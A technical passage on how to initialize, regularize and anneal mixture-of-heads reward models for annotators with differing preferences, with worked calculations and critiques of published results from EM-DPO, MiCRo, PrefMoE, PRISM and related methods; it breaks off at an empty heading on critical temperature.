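Initializing the heads as copies of a pooled model avoids that race, and adding a little noise lets the copies separate. With two heads, a developer can add a small random perturbation to one and subtract it from the other, so that their average is still the pooled model. The heads then separate slowly, because little of the perturbation lies along the direction in which the types differ. With 4,096 features, the typical cosine between a random direction and that one is 0.016. If the perturbation is a thousandth of the size of the final separation, the part along that direction has to double about 16 times. Larger noise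 speeds up separation but damages what the pooled model has learned.

Upcycling also starts from copies. It turns a trained dense model into a mixture of experts by copying some of its layers into every expert and adding a new router. If the router sends different inputs to different experts, the copies receive different gradients and diverge. But the experts in an upcycled reward model, like *PrefMoE*, would specialize in kinds of input rather than in annotators. If an E-step assigns annotators to the copies instead, the copies fit every annotator equally well, so something else has to make them differ.

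The standard protection against a bad initialization is to train the mixture from several random starts and keep the run with the highest likelihood on withheld choices. If each run succeeds with probability $p$, all $R$ runs fail with probability $(1-p)^R$. In the Gaussian simulations of Barazandeh and Razaviyayn, the better of the two methods succeeded in about 90% of runs with three components. At that rate, two runs give a 99% chance of at least one success. At a 5% success rate, which is within their range for fifteen components, a 95% chance requires 59 runs.

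That many runs take a lot of compute with full language models. Chidambaram and colleagues report about 15 minutes per DPO run on eight H100 GPUs. If that is the time to train one head for one round, four heads and five rounds take about five hours, and 59 restarts take about 12 days. Linear heads on frozen features train quickly enough to restart hundreds of times. A developer could use them to search for a grouping, then use the best run's responsibilities for the first M-step of the full model.

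Restarts also can't fix a problem that every run shares. If every run starts with components that are exact copies of each other, every run produces a pooled model. If the data do not identify the types, choosing the run with the highest likelihood won't identify them either.

### EM-DPO on GlobalOpinionQA

EM-DPO shows how hard it is to judge an initialization from published results. Its algorithm listing begins with identical model copies, but Chidambaram and colleagues start from k-means assignments. The two descriptions are compatible if k-means supplies the responsibilities for the first M-step, because the copies would then train on different users. They suggest initializing from annotator demographics or a language model's predictions instead, but test neither.

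Their larger experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of national survey results. They simulated 1,500 training users and 400 test users from Britain (15%), Indonesia (20%), Mexico (30%) and Pakistan (35%). For each user, they drew answers to 32 questions from the country's survey distribution and paired each answer with a randomly chosen rejected one, which gave 48,000 training comparisons. GPT-4 wrote ten rephrasings of each question, and the test used wordings held out from training, so it measured accuracy on familiar questions in new words. They ran EM-DPO for five iterations.

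The researchers compared it with plain DPO, with DPO on k-means clusters and with DPO on the true countries. The table shows accuracy, followed by the reward margin in parentheses:

| Training | Policies | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 68.1% (0.61) | 73.2% (1.14) | 75.4% (1.19) | 75.4% (1.19) |
| K-means, then DPO | 2 | 70.2% (0.75) | 71.8% (1.23) | 74.7% (1.31) | 76.5% (1.16) |
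| EM-DPO | 4 | 71.0% (0.85) | 71.5% (1.47) | 74.7% (1.56) | 76.7% (1.62) |
| DPO with true labels | 4 | 70.3% (0.73) | 74.0% (1.30) | 73.8% (1.23) | 77.9% (1.18) |

Accuracy differs little between the methods. Plain DPO beats EM-DPO in Indonesia and Mexico, and in Mexico it also beats the models trained on the true labels. Averaged over the four countries, plain DPO scores 73.0%, k-means 73.3%, EM-DPO 73.5% and the models trained on the true labels 74.0%. Knowing every user's country adds only one point to the pooled model, so no initialization could have shown much benefit on this test. The standard error of a single accuracy is again almost three points.

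The comparison with k-means is also unfair. K-means had two clusters, while EM-DPO had four heads, a number chosen by tuning on validation data. Each country's score comes from the policy with the highest reward margin there, so four policies have more chances than two to score well by luck. If the policies were equally good and their errors independent, the best of four would beat the average by 1.03 standard errors and the best of two by 0.56. For accuracy, that difference is about 1.3 points, while EM-DPO's average lead over k-means is 0.2 points. The real advantage from having more policies is smaller, because all policies answer the same questions and are selected by margin instead of accuracy, but it could still explain that lead.

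EM-DPO has a clearer lead in reward margin, averaging 1.38 against 1.11 for k-means, 1.03 for plain DPO and 1.11 for the true labels. Longer training is a more likely explanation than the one Chidambaram and colleagues suggest, which is that EM-DPO found structure within the labeled groups. The simulation has no such structure, since users from one country all draw their answers from the same distribution. If the heads keep their parameters between iterations, they go through the data five times, and further training can enlarge the rewards without changing which answer scores higher.

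The paper doesn't report a run of EM from random assignments, which would show how much the k-means initialization helps. It also doesn't report DPO on the k-means clusters that initialized the four heads, which would show what EM adds to the clustering. Nor does it report how many users from each country were assigned to each head, so the results don't show whether the heads correspond to countries at all.

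### Starting from individual annotators

Another option is to initialize each head on one person's comparisons. ClusterDPO, the practical algorithm in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, picks K users at random and trains a separate starting policy on each user's comparisons. It assigns everyone else at random, but those assignments have almost no effect, because each later round reassigns K users to their best-fitting policies and then trains only on those users. Elsewhere, the paper describes the initialization only as a random assignment of all users, which would make the starting policies much more alike.

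Seeding each head with a random user often misses a type. With K equally common types, K random users cover all of them with probability $K!/K^K$, which is 50% for two types, 22% for three and 9% for four. With the four country shares in GlobalOpinionQA, the probability would be under 8%. When two seed users share a type, the mixture starts with two similar heads for that type and none for another. A head trained on one person can also memorize that person's mistakes, especially if it has only 32 comparisons.

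The paper's own experiment was not sensitive to these problems. It used two clusters and the five most prolific workers in the Reddit TL;DR data, with 5,373 training comparisons each. Clustered reward models built on LLaMA3 8B predicted the workers' choices better than a pooled model ($p < 0.006$), but the experiment did not compare different starting points. Five people can be split into two nonempty groups in only 15 ways, so a developer could try them all.

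A more deliberate method picks annotators who disagree with one another as much as possible, but this tends to select careless ones. Suppose two types differ on one comparison in ten, and every annotator follows their type's preference 80% of the time. Two annotators of the same type then agree on 68% of comparisons, and two of different types agree on 64%. Someone who clicks at random agrees with everybody 50% of the time, so they look much more unusual than a member of the other type.

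Members of a real type depart from the pooled model consistently, so a developer can split each candidate's comparisons in half and check whether the departures in one half predict those in the other. Random clicking fails this check, but a consistent, uninteresting habit can still pass it.

### Finding the disagreement before training

The same check can cover all annotators at once if the heads are linear in frozen features. Let $d_{ij}$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in annotator $i$'s comparison $j$, and let $e_{ij}$ be the pooled model's residual, as before. Add up the products for every pair of different comparisons by the same person:

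$$M = \sum_i \sum_{j \neq j'} e_{ij}\, e_{ij'}\, d_{ij}\, d_{ij'}^{\top}.$$

If people's departures from the pooled model were unrelated from one comparison to the next, $M$ would average to zero. The leading eigenvector of $M$ estimates the best direction of separation. A developer can start the heads slightly to either side of the pooled model along this direction, or group annotators by the sign of the projection of $\sum_j e_{ij} d_{ij}$ onto it. With K types, up to K − 1 directions may matter, and clustering annotators by their projections onto those directions gives the initial grouping.

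This method, called a spectral start, uses only second moments of the data, so it can work with two comparisons per person. EM still needs more than two per person to estimate the types' sizes and strengths.

Random-matrix theory gives a rough estimate of the data required. Suppose there are 1,000 annotators, 4,096 uncorrelated features and two equally common types with opposite preferences, and that each type's reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. The leading eigenvector starts to carry information about the true direction at about 12 comparisons per person. With 20 comparisons, its cosine with the true direction is about 0.54, compared with 0.016 for a random start. Below the threshold, the eigenvector is essentially no better than a random perturbation. Projecting the features onto a few dozen dimensions lowers the threshold, provided the disputed features are kept.

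Demographic labels can supply a direction when records are too short for this. The labels only need to predict taste weakly, as the 60–40 example showed. But a developer who initializes the heads by country and then finds that they match countries has learned little, especially if each person made few comparisons.

### Pretrained gates, experts and classifiers

Li, Fahlström Myrman and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling Instance-Level Annotator Reliability for Natural Language Labelling Tasks*, provide some direct evidence for warm starts from a related problem. They use one neural network to infer each item's correct label and another to infer the probability that each annotator labels it correctly. Because this model has far more parameters than its predecessors, they found it much harder to train from scratch. Before EM, they therefore train the classifier on labels from a simpler method,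 such as a majority vote, and train the reliability network to predict which annotators agree with those labels. They report that better starting labels led to better final performance.

A majority vote works there because the hidden variable is a correct answer that most annotators know. In a preference mixture, the equivalent of the majority vote is the pooled model, in which all heads are identical. The part of the method that transfers is using a small model, such as a set of linear heads chosen from many restarts, to make the first assignments.

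A mixture can also start from separately trained reward models. MaxMin-RLHF does this, though Chakraborty and colleagues don't explain what makes its starting models differ. EM needed four iterations to put every user in the right cluster, so it seems to have corrected an imperfect start. In one of the three datasets, half the users wanted answers that an elementary school pupil could follow, and the other half wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could follow. When preferences are this opposed, every comparison is strong evidence of which cluster a user belongs to, so the starting models matter less.

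If the experts already represent the types well, a developer can freeze them and fit only the mixture weights. Bohne and colleagues describe a similar option, with fixed expert policies and a trainable gate. When the weights are the same for all prompts, the log-likelihood $\sum_i \log \sum_k w_k L_{ik}$ is concave in the weights, so EM started from positive weights approaches the global maximum. However, the mixture can find only the types that someone anticipated.

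MoE-DPO was tested with a warm start for the gate instead. Bohne and colleagues combined 25,000 comparisons of film reviews with 25,000 of book reviews and pretrained a linear gate for 5,000 steps to recognize which source a prompt came from. It reached about 65% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. They then trained two heads on a shared GPT-2, either keeping the gate frozen or training it along with the heads:

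| Training | Film sentiment | Book sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| MoE-DPO, frozen gate | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| MoE-DPO, trainable gate | 0.639 | 0.734 |

Training the gate further improved the book score by 0.025, about four standard errors of the difference, and left the film score unchanged. The pretrained gate was therefore not the best final gate for books. The results do not show whether pretraining helped, because there is no run with an untrained gate.

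The experiment also has no types in the sense of this mixture model. The researchers score films and books with the same sentiment reward, so the two sources differ in topic but not in what people want. A gate that separates them can improve the policies, but we can't learn anything from it about disagreement among annotators.

### When a warm start locks in the wrong groups

If clustering finds the wrong groups, it has most likely grouped by topic, because text embeddings encode topic strongly. For their k-means baseline, Chidambaram and colleagues use the language model RoBERTa-Large to embed the texts each user preferred, then cluster users by their average embedding. That average reflects both what the user was asked about and which answers they liked.

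Averaging over more texts reduces the influence of topic, but slowly. Suppose topic varies between texts with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction of the embedding, while two equally common types of user are at +0.1 and −0.1 along another. The average of $m$ texts then has a topic variance of $1/m$. Splitting users by topic reduces the k-means error by about $0.64/m$, and splitting them by taste reduces it by 0.01. K-means therefore splits users by topic until each has supplied about 64 texts. Users in GlobalOpinionQA had 32, and those in the personality experiment had one, although the relative strength of topic and taste in those embeddings is unknown. Clustering on the chosen text's embedding minus the rejected one's would remove whatever the two responses share, including most of the topic.

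EM can correct a topic grouping if every annotator judges a similar mix of prompts, because neither head then has an overall advantage from knowing an annotator's topic better, and differences in taste can decide the responsibilities. If some people judge only films and others only books, EM reinforces the grouping. Suppose the film head gives each of the film group's choices a probability of 0.60, and the book head, which has been trained on few films, gives them 0.55. Over 20 comparisons, the odds in favor of the film head are $(0.60/0.55)^{20} \approx 5.7$, so its responsibility is 0.85, even though both heads average over the same two tastes. The next M-step widens the gap. In principle, such a mixture gains nothing over a pooled model, which also takes the prompt as input and can learn separate rules for films and books.

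A pretrained gate is harder to correct with comparison-level assignment. Suppose the gate gives the film head a weight of 0.95 on a film prompt, and the annotator's choice has probability 0.5 under the film head and 0.8 under the book head. The film head's responsibility is still 0.92, so it gets nearly all the training on that choice, and the gate is then trained toward 0.92. With a weight of 0.65, the responsibility would be 0.54, so a less confident gate leaves more room for correction. Under annotator-level assignment, the weight counts only once per person, and seven such choices are enough to outweigh even a weight of 0.95.

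A wrong start can also make the results look reliable. If every run begins from the same clusters, the runs tend to agree on the final types even if those types aren't real, so a test of stability has to vary the start as well as the order of the data. When annotators choose their own prompts, a developer can have them all judge a common set of prompts and compute the initial responsibilities only from those judgments, so that differences in topic don't affect the first grouping.

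## Do regularizers keep every head in use, and at what cost?

A good initialization affects only the beginning of training. A regularizer, which is an extra term in the training loss, keeps acting until the end. Let $s_{ik}$ be head $k$'s share of item $i$. The item can be a prompt, a comparison or an annotator, and the share can be a mixture weight or a responsibility. Let $\bar s_k$ be the average of that share over all items. Regularizers for mixtures act on the average shares, on the shares of each item, or on the heads' rewards:

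- A balance penalty, such as $\sum_k (\bar s_k - 1/K)^2$, grows when some heads get more of the data than others. It works against an absorbing head.
- An entropy term, $H_i = -\sum_k s_{ik}\log s_{ik}$, measures the spread of one item across the heads. Rewarding entropy gives every head a share of every item, which also works against an absorbing head. Penalizing it pushes each item into a single head, which works against duplicate heads.
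- A repulsion term, such as $\sum_{k<l}\rho_{kl}^2$, grows as the heads become more alike. Here $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between the reward differences that heads $k$ and $l$ give to the same comparisons. This term works against duplicate heads directly.

None of these terms measures how well a head predicts new choices, so they offer no protection against memorizing heads.

### Penalties for unequal use

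*PrefMoE* uses the balance penalty above with four experts and a coefficient of 0.01. The penalty expands to $\sum_k \bar s_k^2 - 1/K$. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* defines the effective number of experts as $1/\sum_k \bar s_k^2$, which is K under equal use and 1 when one expert takes all the weight. The penalty therefore falls only when this number rises. Large language models use a similar penalty, which *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives as $K\sum_k f_k P_k$, where $f_k$ is the fraction of tokens that the router sends to expert $k$ and $P_k$ is the router's average probability for that expert. For the squared version, *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) derives that equal use is the only minimum.

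Equal use is the wrong target when the types differ in size. If 90% of annotators belong to one type and 10% to the other, two heads that recover both types perfectly still incur a squared-deviation penalty of $(0.9-0.5)^2 + (0.1-0.5)^2 = 0.32$. An even split incurs no penalty, although it assigns 40% of annotators to the wrong head.

The harm depends on the coefficient $\lambda$ and on the strength of the evidence. If every annotator's type is obvious, training only has to estimate the larger type's weight $w$, by maximizing

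$$0.9\log w + 0.1\log(1-w) - 2\lambda\big(w-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

The best $w$ is 0.899 with a coefficient of 0.01, so the bias is negligible, but it drops to 0.72 with a coefficient of 1. When the likelihood is flat, however, as it can be with one comparison per person, the regularizer determines the weights even if its coefficient is tiny.

A balance penalty helps mainly by keeping the heads trainable. Suppose two heads are close to the pooled model and have weights $w$ and $1-w$. Repeating the earlier derivation with these weights shows that the likelihood gain from separating the heads by a given distance is proportional to $w(1-w)$. This product is 0.25 for equal weights and about 0.01 when one head has 99% of the weight. The gain is therefore about 25 times as large with equal weights, which makes real types easier to find.

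If the heads don't separate, however, the penalty only evens out their weights, which turns an absorbing head into a set of duplicates.

Balance losses have a similar drawback in language models. In models with 64 routed experts per layer, *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (2026) compared a balance loss with a balancing rule that sends no gradient to the router. The loss made the router's weight vectors for different experts nearly three times more similar than the rule did. *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE* (2025) also found that a balance loss made experts overlap and routing more uniform. The loss doesn't depend on the experts' parameters, so its gradient carries no information about which expert suits a token.

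Developers of language models have another reason to accept this drawback. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that balance losses also spread the work evenly across hardware. A reward model with small heads can run all of them on every comparison, so it gains nothing from an even load.

### Does the penalty work in a reward model?

*PrefMoE* calls its penalty essential and reports, in one sentence, that without it routing collapsed to a single expert within 1,000 epochs (a full run is 10,000). This is direct evidence that the penalty can prevent collapse, but the paper gives no scores or number of runs for this ablation and tests only one penalty coefficient.

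In the main experiments, more experts led to better robot policies. The average score on six locomotion tasks rose from 77.4 with one expert to 84.3 with four. The difference was negligible when 10 annotators supplied the labels and substantial with 100. When the researchers flipped an additional 30% of the labels, the four-expert model kept 88% of its score and the one-expert model kept 74%.

Since these experts can't specialize in annotators, the gains must come from something else. They may come from the extra parameters of four experts, or from averaging their rewards, which can cancel some of their errors. The paper doesn't include a comparison with four equally weighted experts, which would show how much the routing adds. It attributes weak results on some tasks to annotators who agreed with each other, which left the router with nearly equal weights. Nearly equal weights on every trajectory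 incur almost no balance penalty, so the penalty could not have corrected them even if the annotators had disagreed.

### Rewarding uncertainty on every prompt

*MiCRo* adds an entropy reward for each prompt's mixture weights, with a coefficient of 0.5. With two heads, the reward is $0.5\log 2 = 0.347$ nats when the weights are equal and zero when one head has all the weight.

Suppose the two heads give an observed choice probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. Equal weights give it a probability of 0.5, and routing entirely to the better head raises the log-likelihood by $\log(0.7/0.5) = 0.336$. This gain is slightly less than the penalty, so equal weights do better under the regularized objective. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the gain is 0.588, and routing entirely to the better head does better.

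That calculation favors routing because it considers only choices that the better head predicts correctly. If that head is calibrated, a probability of 0.7 means it is wrong 30% of the time, and the average gain is much smaller:

| Better head's probability | Cost of certain routing | Gain when the head is right | Average gain | Best weight on the better head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.347 | 0.336 | 0.082 | 0.62 |
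| 0.9 | 0.347 | 0.588 | 0.368 | 0.79 |

The last column gives the compromise that maximizes the average objective. Even when one head fits a prompt's comparisons perfectly and predicts a strong preference, the other head keeps a fifth of the weight.

The entropy reward for equal weights grows with the number of heads. With five heads it is $0.5\log 5 = 0.805$ nats, more than the 0.693 nats that a perfect prediction gains over a coin toss. The reward favors duplicate heads, because a mixture with several copies of a good head can spread its weight over them without losing accuracy.

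*MiCRo*'s published heads fit this prediction. Of the ten trained on RPR, three score above 90% on clarity and below 34% on creativity, while six score below 38% on clarity and above 70% on creativity. However, the data may contain two main patterns. The paper's ablations vary the numbers of heads and labeled examples but not the entropy coefficient, so neither *MiCRo* nor *PrefMoE* shows how much regularization is enough.

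### Best heads and routed predictions

*MiCRo* compares a single head, a static mixture with the same weights for every prompt, and the full method, all on the same frozen network. It reports two kinds of accuracy, both averaged over attributes. The best-head score uses the head that does best on the test set for each attribute, which inflates any mixture's score. The routed score uses the mixture's own weights. I calculated the static mixture's best-head scores from the percentage improvements in the paper.

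| Model | HelpSteer2, best head | HelpSteer2, routed | RPR, best head | RPR, routed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 76.3% | 76.3% | 65.9% | 65.9% |
| Static mixture | about 80% | 76.0% | about 87% | 78.4% |
| Full method | 81.1% | 78.3% | 92.1% | 82.2% |

On HelpSteer2, some heads in the static mixture beat the single model on particular attributes, but combining the heads with fixed weights gives no improvement. The full method does better, partly because the researchers retrain the router, after training the heads, on 50 examples per attribute that state what the user wants. This stage has no entropy reward. It sets the router's targets by raising each head's likelihood to the power of 1,000 on HelpSteer2 and 10,000 on RPR. At a power of 1,000, a head that gives the choice a probability of 0.71 gets over a million times the target weight of an equally weighted head that gives it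 0.70. The final routing is therefore much sharper than the entropy reward would allow.

The routed RPR score for the static mixture is doubtful. The paper lists identical accuracies on all nine attributes for static mixtures trained on RPR and on HelpSteer2, so at least one row is probably wrong.

### Balanced on average, confident on each item

A developer can reward the entropy of the average shares while penalizing the entropy of each item's shares. *Switching Linear Attention* (2026) does this in a sequence model whose mixture components tend to collapse without regularization. With equal coefficients, the two terms add up to the mutual information between items and heads:

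$$I = H(\bar s) - \frac1n\sum_i H_i.$$

For two heads, the quantities compare as follows:

| Outcome | Balance penalty | Average item entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One absorbing head | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate heads with equal weights | 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Two real types, 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Two real types, 90% and 10% | 0.32 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Memorizing heads, random halves | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

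Mutual information distinguishes duplicate heads from real types, which the balance penalty can't. It still favors equally common types over unequal ones, and it gives memorizing heads the highest possible score. It also encourages overconfidence when each item is a single comparison. If two accurate heads give a choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first head's correct responsibility is 0.8, but the entropy penalty pushes it toward 1, which the heads can achieve by inflating their rewards.

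Bohne and colleagues list several related terms in an appendix on Mix-DPO and MoE-DPO:

| Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|
| $\lambda_{\text{ent}}$ | Rewards the entropy of the responsibilities |
| $\lambda_{\text{conf}}$ | Penalizes the same entropy |
| $\lambda_{\text{unif}}$ | Pulls the responsibilities toward equal shares |
| $\lambda_w$ | Pulls the responsibilities toward the mixture weights |
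| $\lambda_{\text{global}}$ | Pulls each prompt's mixture weights toward equal shares |

The divergence from equal shares is $\log K$ minus the entropy, so the first three coefficients all control the same quantity. The last term is the same as *MiCRo*'s entropy reward, apart from a constant. If $p_{ik}$ is the probability that head $k$ gives to choice $i$, maximizing the objective over the responsibilities gives

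$$\gamma_{ik} \propto w_k^{\lambda_w/T}\,p_{ik}^{1/T}, \qquad T = \lambda_{\text{ent}} - \lambda_{\text{conf}} + \lambda_{\text{unif}} + \lambda_w.$$

The ordinary E-step sets $\lambda_w = 1$ and the other coefficients to zero. The formula printed in the appendix reverses the signs of $\lambda_{\text{ent}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{conf}}$. With equal weights, choice probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, $\lambda_w = 1$ and $\lambda_{\text{ent}} = 0.5$, the entropy reward should lower the first head's responsibility from 0.80 to 0.72, but the printed formula raises it to 0.94. Bohne and colleagues recommend different terms for early and late training, but none of their reported experiments uses any of them.

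### A prior on the mixture weights

A Dirichlet prior is a probability distribution over sets of weights, with density proportional to $\prod_k w_k^{a-1}$. If $N_k$ is head $k$'s total responsibility over $n$ annotators, the M-step for the weights becomes

$$w_k = \frac{N_k + a - 1}{n + K(a-1)}.$$

Setting $a = 2$ adds one imaginary annotator to each head. With 100 annotators split 90 to 10, the weights become 0.892 and 0.108, and this distortion shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The distortion from a balance penalty on average shares does not shrink, because the penalty's strength relative to the average log-likelihood does not depend on the number of annotators.

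The prior also stops a weight from reaching zero. With 1,000 annotators and two heads, a head with no responsibility keeps a weight of about 0.001. That head can recover if it fits a minority well, but the prior doesn't help it learn to, because the head's gradients are still tiny.

Choosing $a$ below 1 does the opposite and removes heads with very little responsibility. This can be useful when K exceeds the number of types. *Overfitting Bayesian Mixture Models with an Unknown Number of Components* (2015) summarizes a theorem by Rousseau and Mengersen about this case. If each component has $d$ parameters, surplus components tend to become duplicates with substantial weights when all the Dirichlet parameters are above $d/2$, and lose their weight as the data grow when all the Dirichlet parameters are below $d/2$. An analyst can fix duplicates by merging them and adding their weights, as *CliPS*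 (2026) explains.

A linear head with 4,096 features has $d/2 = 2{,}048$, so any ordinary choice of $a$ would fall in the range where extra heads empty. But the theorem describes a full Bayesian posterior with unlimited data, and *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) notes that the theorem also places conditions on the model. EM finds a single solution, which can still contain duplicate heads.

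### Heads of equal size

Optimal transport can require every head to receive the same total responsibility. The E-step then chooses positive multipliers $c_k$ such that

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{c_k L_{ik}}{\sum_l c_l L_{il}}, \qquad \sum_i \gamma_{ik} = \frac nK.$$

The Sinkhorn algorithm finds these responsibilities by alternately rescaling the table's columns to equal totals and its rows to sum to one.

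This counteracts the compounding lead that produces an absorbing head. In the earlier example, head A's likelihood was 6.7 times head B's for every annotator. Giving B a multiplier 6.7 times as large as A's cancels that lead and gives each head a responsibility of one half. Only differences between annotators can then affect the assignment, though identical heads remain identical.

Requiring equal use of the heads severely distorts them when the annotator types have different sizes. Suppose 90% of annotators pick the first response with probability 0.8 and the other 10% pick it with probability 0.2. Even if the E-step ranks everyone perfectly, an equal split assigns the minority's head another 40% of the population from the majority. After refitting, that head gives the first response a probability of $(0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2)/0.5 = 0.68$, so it predicts the majority's choice. A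 developer who knows the true proportions can require a 90–10 split instead, but estimating them from the responsibilities again lets one head's lead compound.

Some language models approach equal sizes more gradually. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* attributes to Wang and colleagues a method in which the router adds a bias to each expert's score before selecting experts. After every batch, the bias rises by a small step if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls if it received more. The bias plays the same role as $\log c_k$. The method adds no gradient that could compete with the main loss, but it still aims for equal sizes.

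### Pushing the heads apart

Repulsion discourages duplicate heads, but it can also penalize accurate ones. Suppose two types agree on 90% of comparisons and have opposite preferences on the rest. If every reward difference is +1 or −1, with both signs equally common, the correlation between accurate heads is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$, and the squared-correlation penalty is 0.64. Training can lower this penalty by making the heads reward qualities that both types value, such as coherence, differently. With three or more heads, a developer can reduce this problem by subtracting the pooled model's rewards first, so that the penalty compares only the heads' departures from the common preference.

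If the regularizer penalizes small distances between rewards instead of high correlations, the heads can move apart simply by making their rewards larger, which makes the responsibilities overconfident. Both kinds of repulsion can also produce spurious types when the annotators all agree. Neither kind keeps heads in use, because a head with zero weight can differ from the others by any amount without affecting the likelihood. *MiCRo*, *PrefMoE* and Bohne and colleagues don't test repulsion or equal-size assignment, so the arguments for and against both rest on derivation.

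### Uncertain heads and frozen heads

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, let each head express uncertainty. Their reward model is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of conversations. Each head gives a response a mean reward and a standard deviation. If the chosen response leads by $m$ and the two standard deviations are $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the head gives the choice a probability of approximately

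$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}}\right).$$

When a head predicts the wrong response, it can lower its loss by raising the standard deviations, which moves the predicted probability toward 0.5. Larger standard deviations also shrink the gradient on the mean rewards. A head can therefore keep its preference and become uncertain about conflicting comparisons instead of moving toward a compromise.

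The researchers keep each standard deviation between 0.3 and 5. A lead of 2 then gives a probability between 0.61 and 0.87, and the factor that scales the gradient ranges from 0.22 to 0.97. Uncertainty can therefore reduce the influence of conflicting data but not eliminate it. For any one comparison, the likelihood depends only on the ratio in the formula, so an uncertain head and one with a weak preference can give the same likelihood.

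The fixed equal mixture weights in the first training stage probably do more to keep the heads in use. If one of eight heads gives a choice a probability near 1 and the others give it 0.5, the first head's responsibility is 0.22 and each of the others has 0.11. Because the mixture weights are fixed, they can't increase this lead. The heads' mean-reward weights also start at right angles to one another, which breaks the initial symmetry.

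In the second stage, Zhou and colleagues freeze the heads and train only a router, which can give a head little or no weight but can't change it. However, this stage allows one head to score the chosen response and another to score the rejected one. With equal weights on eight heads, these cross-head pairs make up seven eighths of the mixture. The first stage leaves each head's additive constant undetermined, so the cross-head probabilities depend partly on arbitrary offsets.

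The full model averaged 79.1% on HelpSteer2 and 83.2% on RPR, compared with 78.3% and 82.2% for *MiCRo*. The RPR test set has 699 comparisons, which implies a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the one-point lead there could be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues don't report accuracy for a version trained without the variance term.

They do test the variance when training policies. With Llama 3.1 8B as the policy, training on the full reward distribution gave a score of 6.55 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, compared with 6.15 for the router-weighted means alone and 4.05 for a single-head reward model. Both mixture rewards use the same trained heads, so comparing these rewards can't show whether the variance helped the heads specialize.

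Their heads do specialize somewhat. On RPR, they form two groups with opposed preferences, as expected from a dataset that pairs every stated context with another that reverses the preference. But the researchers describe two of the eight heads as having exactly the same specialties, complexity and verbosity, so keeping every head in training did not make them all distinct.

### Which methods produce specialization?

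Balance penalties, entropy rewards, equal-size assignment and fixed equal weights help keep heads in use by giving each one a share of the training signal. They don't add information about who disagrees with whom, which has to come from several choices linked to the same person or from a description of what the person wanted. In *MiCRo*'s experiments, for example, accuracy on RPR rose from near 70% to at least 82% as the router received 50 context-labeled examples per attribute.

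Keeping every head in use may not be desirable. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* proves that gradient EM can reach a very accurate solution if a model has on the order of $m \log m$ experts for $m$ groups of similar size. This surplus makes it likely that at least one expert starts in each group. With five equal groups, it takes about 11 randomly drawn experts on average to cover them all. In the paper's experiments, unconstrained mixture weights concentrated the routing on about $m$ experts, and the researchers could remove the others without losing accuracy. Load-balancing penalties spread out the routing and prevented this pruning.

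The theorem assumes that different groups have clearly separated inputs, whereas annotators with different tastes can judge the same prompts. Still, it suggests that developers of reward models could instead start with more heads than the expected number of types, leave the weights free and prune the surplus afterwards. Weight alone is a poor guide to which heads to prune, because a head with 2% of the weight may be redundant or may be the only one that represents a small minority. The developer has to check whether removing it makes any annotator's held-out choices harder to predict.

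## Does annealing the soft assignments prevent collapse?

Annealing keeps every annotator's assignment close to uniform across the heads early in training, then gradually sharpens it. This stops one head's early lead from compounding while the heads learn the preferences that all annotators share. But annealing can't make the heads learn different annotator types unless the data support them, and if the starting temperature is too high, it erases the differences between heads that a good initialization created.

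### The tempered E-step

Annealing adds a temperature $T$ to the responsibilities:

$$\gamma_{ik} = \frac{(w_k L_{ik})^{1/T}}{\sum_l (w_l L_{il})^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary E-step. Higher temperatures push every responsibility toward $1/K$, and as $T$ approaches 0 the most likely head's responsibility approaches 1, which is hard assignment. In the earlier example, head A gives each of 20 choices a probability of 0.55, and head B gives each 0.50. The odds in favor of A are $1.1^{20} \approx 6.7$ at $T = 1$ and $1.1^2 = 1.21$ at $T = 10$, so A's responsibility falls from 0.87 to 0.55.

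Ueda and Nakano introduced annealing of the soft assignments in the 1990s as deterministic annealing EM. *Dual-Homotopy Framework for Constrained EM Algorithm* (2026) describes training as running EM at one temperature, moving a step closer to $T = 1$, and starting each level from the parameters found at the previous one. The tempered E-step maximizes $\sum_k q_{ik}\log(w_k L_{ik}) + T H(q_i)$, where $H(q_i)$ is the entropy of the soft assignment. Compared with ordinary EM, this adds an entropy reward that fades out as $T$ approaches 1. The M-step stays the same. At a fixed temperature, a full round of EM never lowers $\sum_i T\log\sum_k (w_k L_{ik})^{1/T}$, which is the log-likelihood when $T = 1$.

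The formula tempers the mixture weights as well as the likelihoods, and that detail matters. The table shows A's responsibility if the heads never change and each M-step only updates the weights:

| E-step | $T = 1$ | $T = 10$, likelihood and weights | $T = 10$, likelihood only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20 | above 0.9999 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

Tempering only the likelihood at $T = 10$ still lets A's lead compound, but ten times more slowly. If the mixing weights are tempered too, the odds settle at $6.7^{1/(T-1)}$, which is 1.24 at $T = 10$ and 6.7 at $T = 2$. At $T = 1$ there is no finite limit. Annealing therefore delays collapse, but if A is still better for everyone when the temperature reaches 1, it absorbs the data then.

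A single temperature also affects annotators unequally. At $T = 10$, someone with 200 comparisons has the same assignment odds as someone with 20 comparisons at $T = 1$, so prolific annotators are the first to influence how the heads specialize.

### The critical temperature

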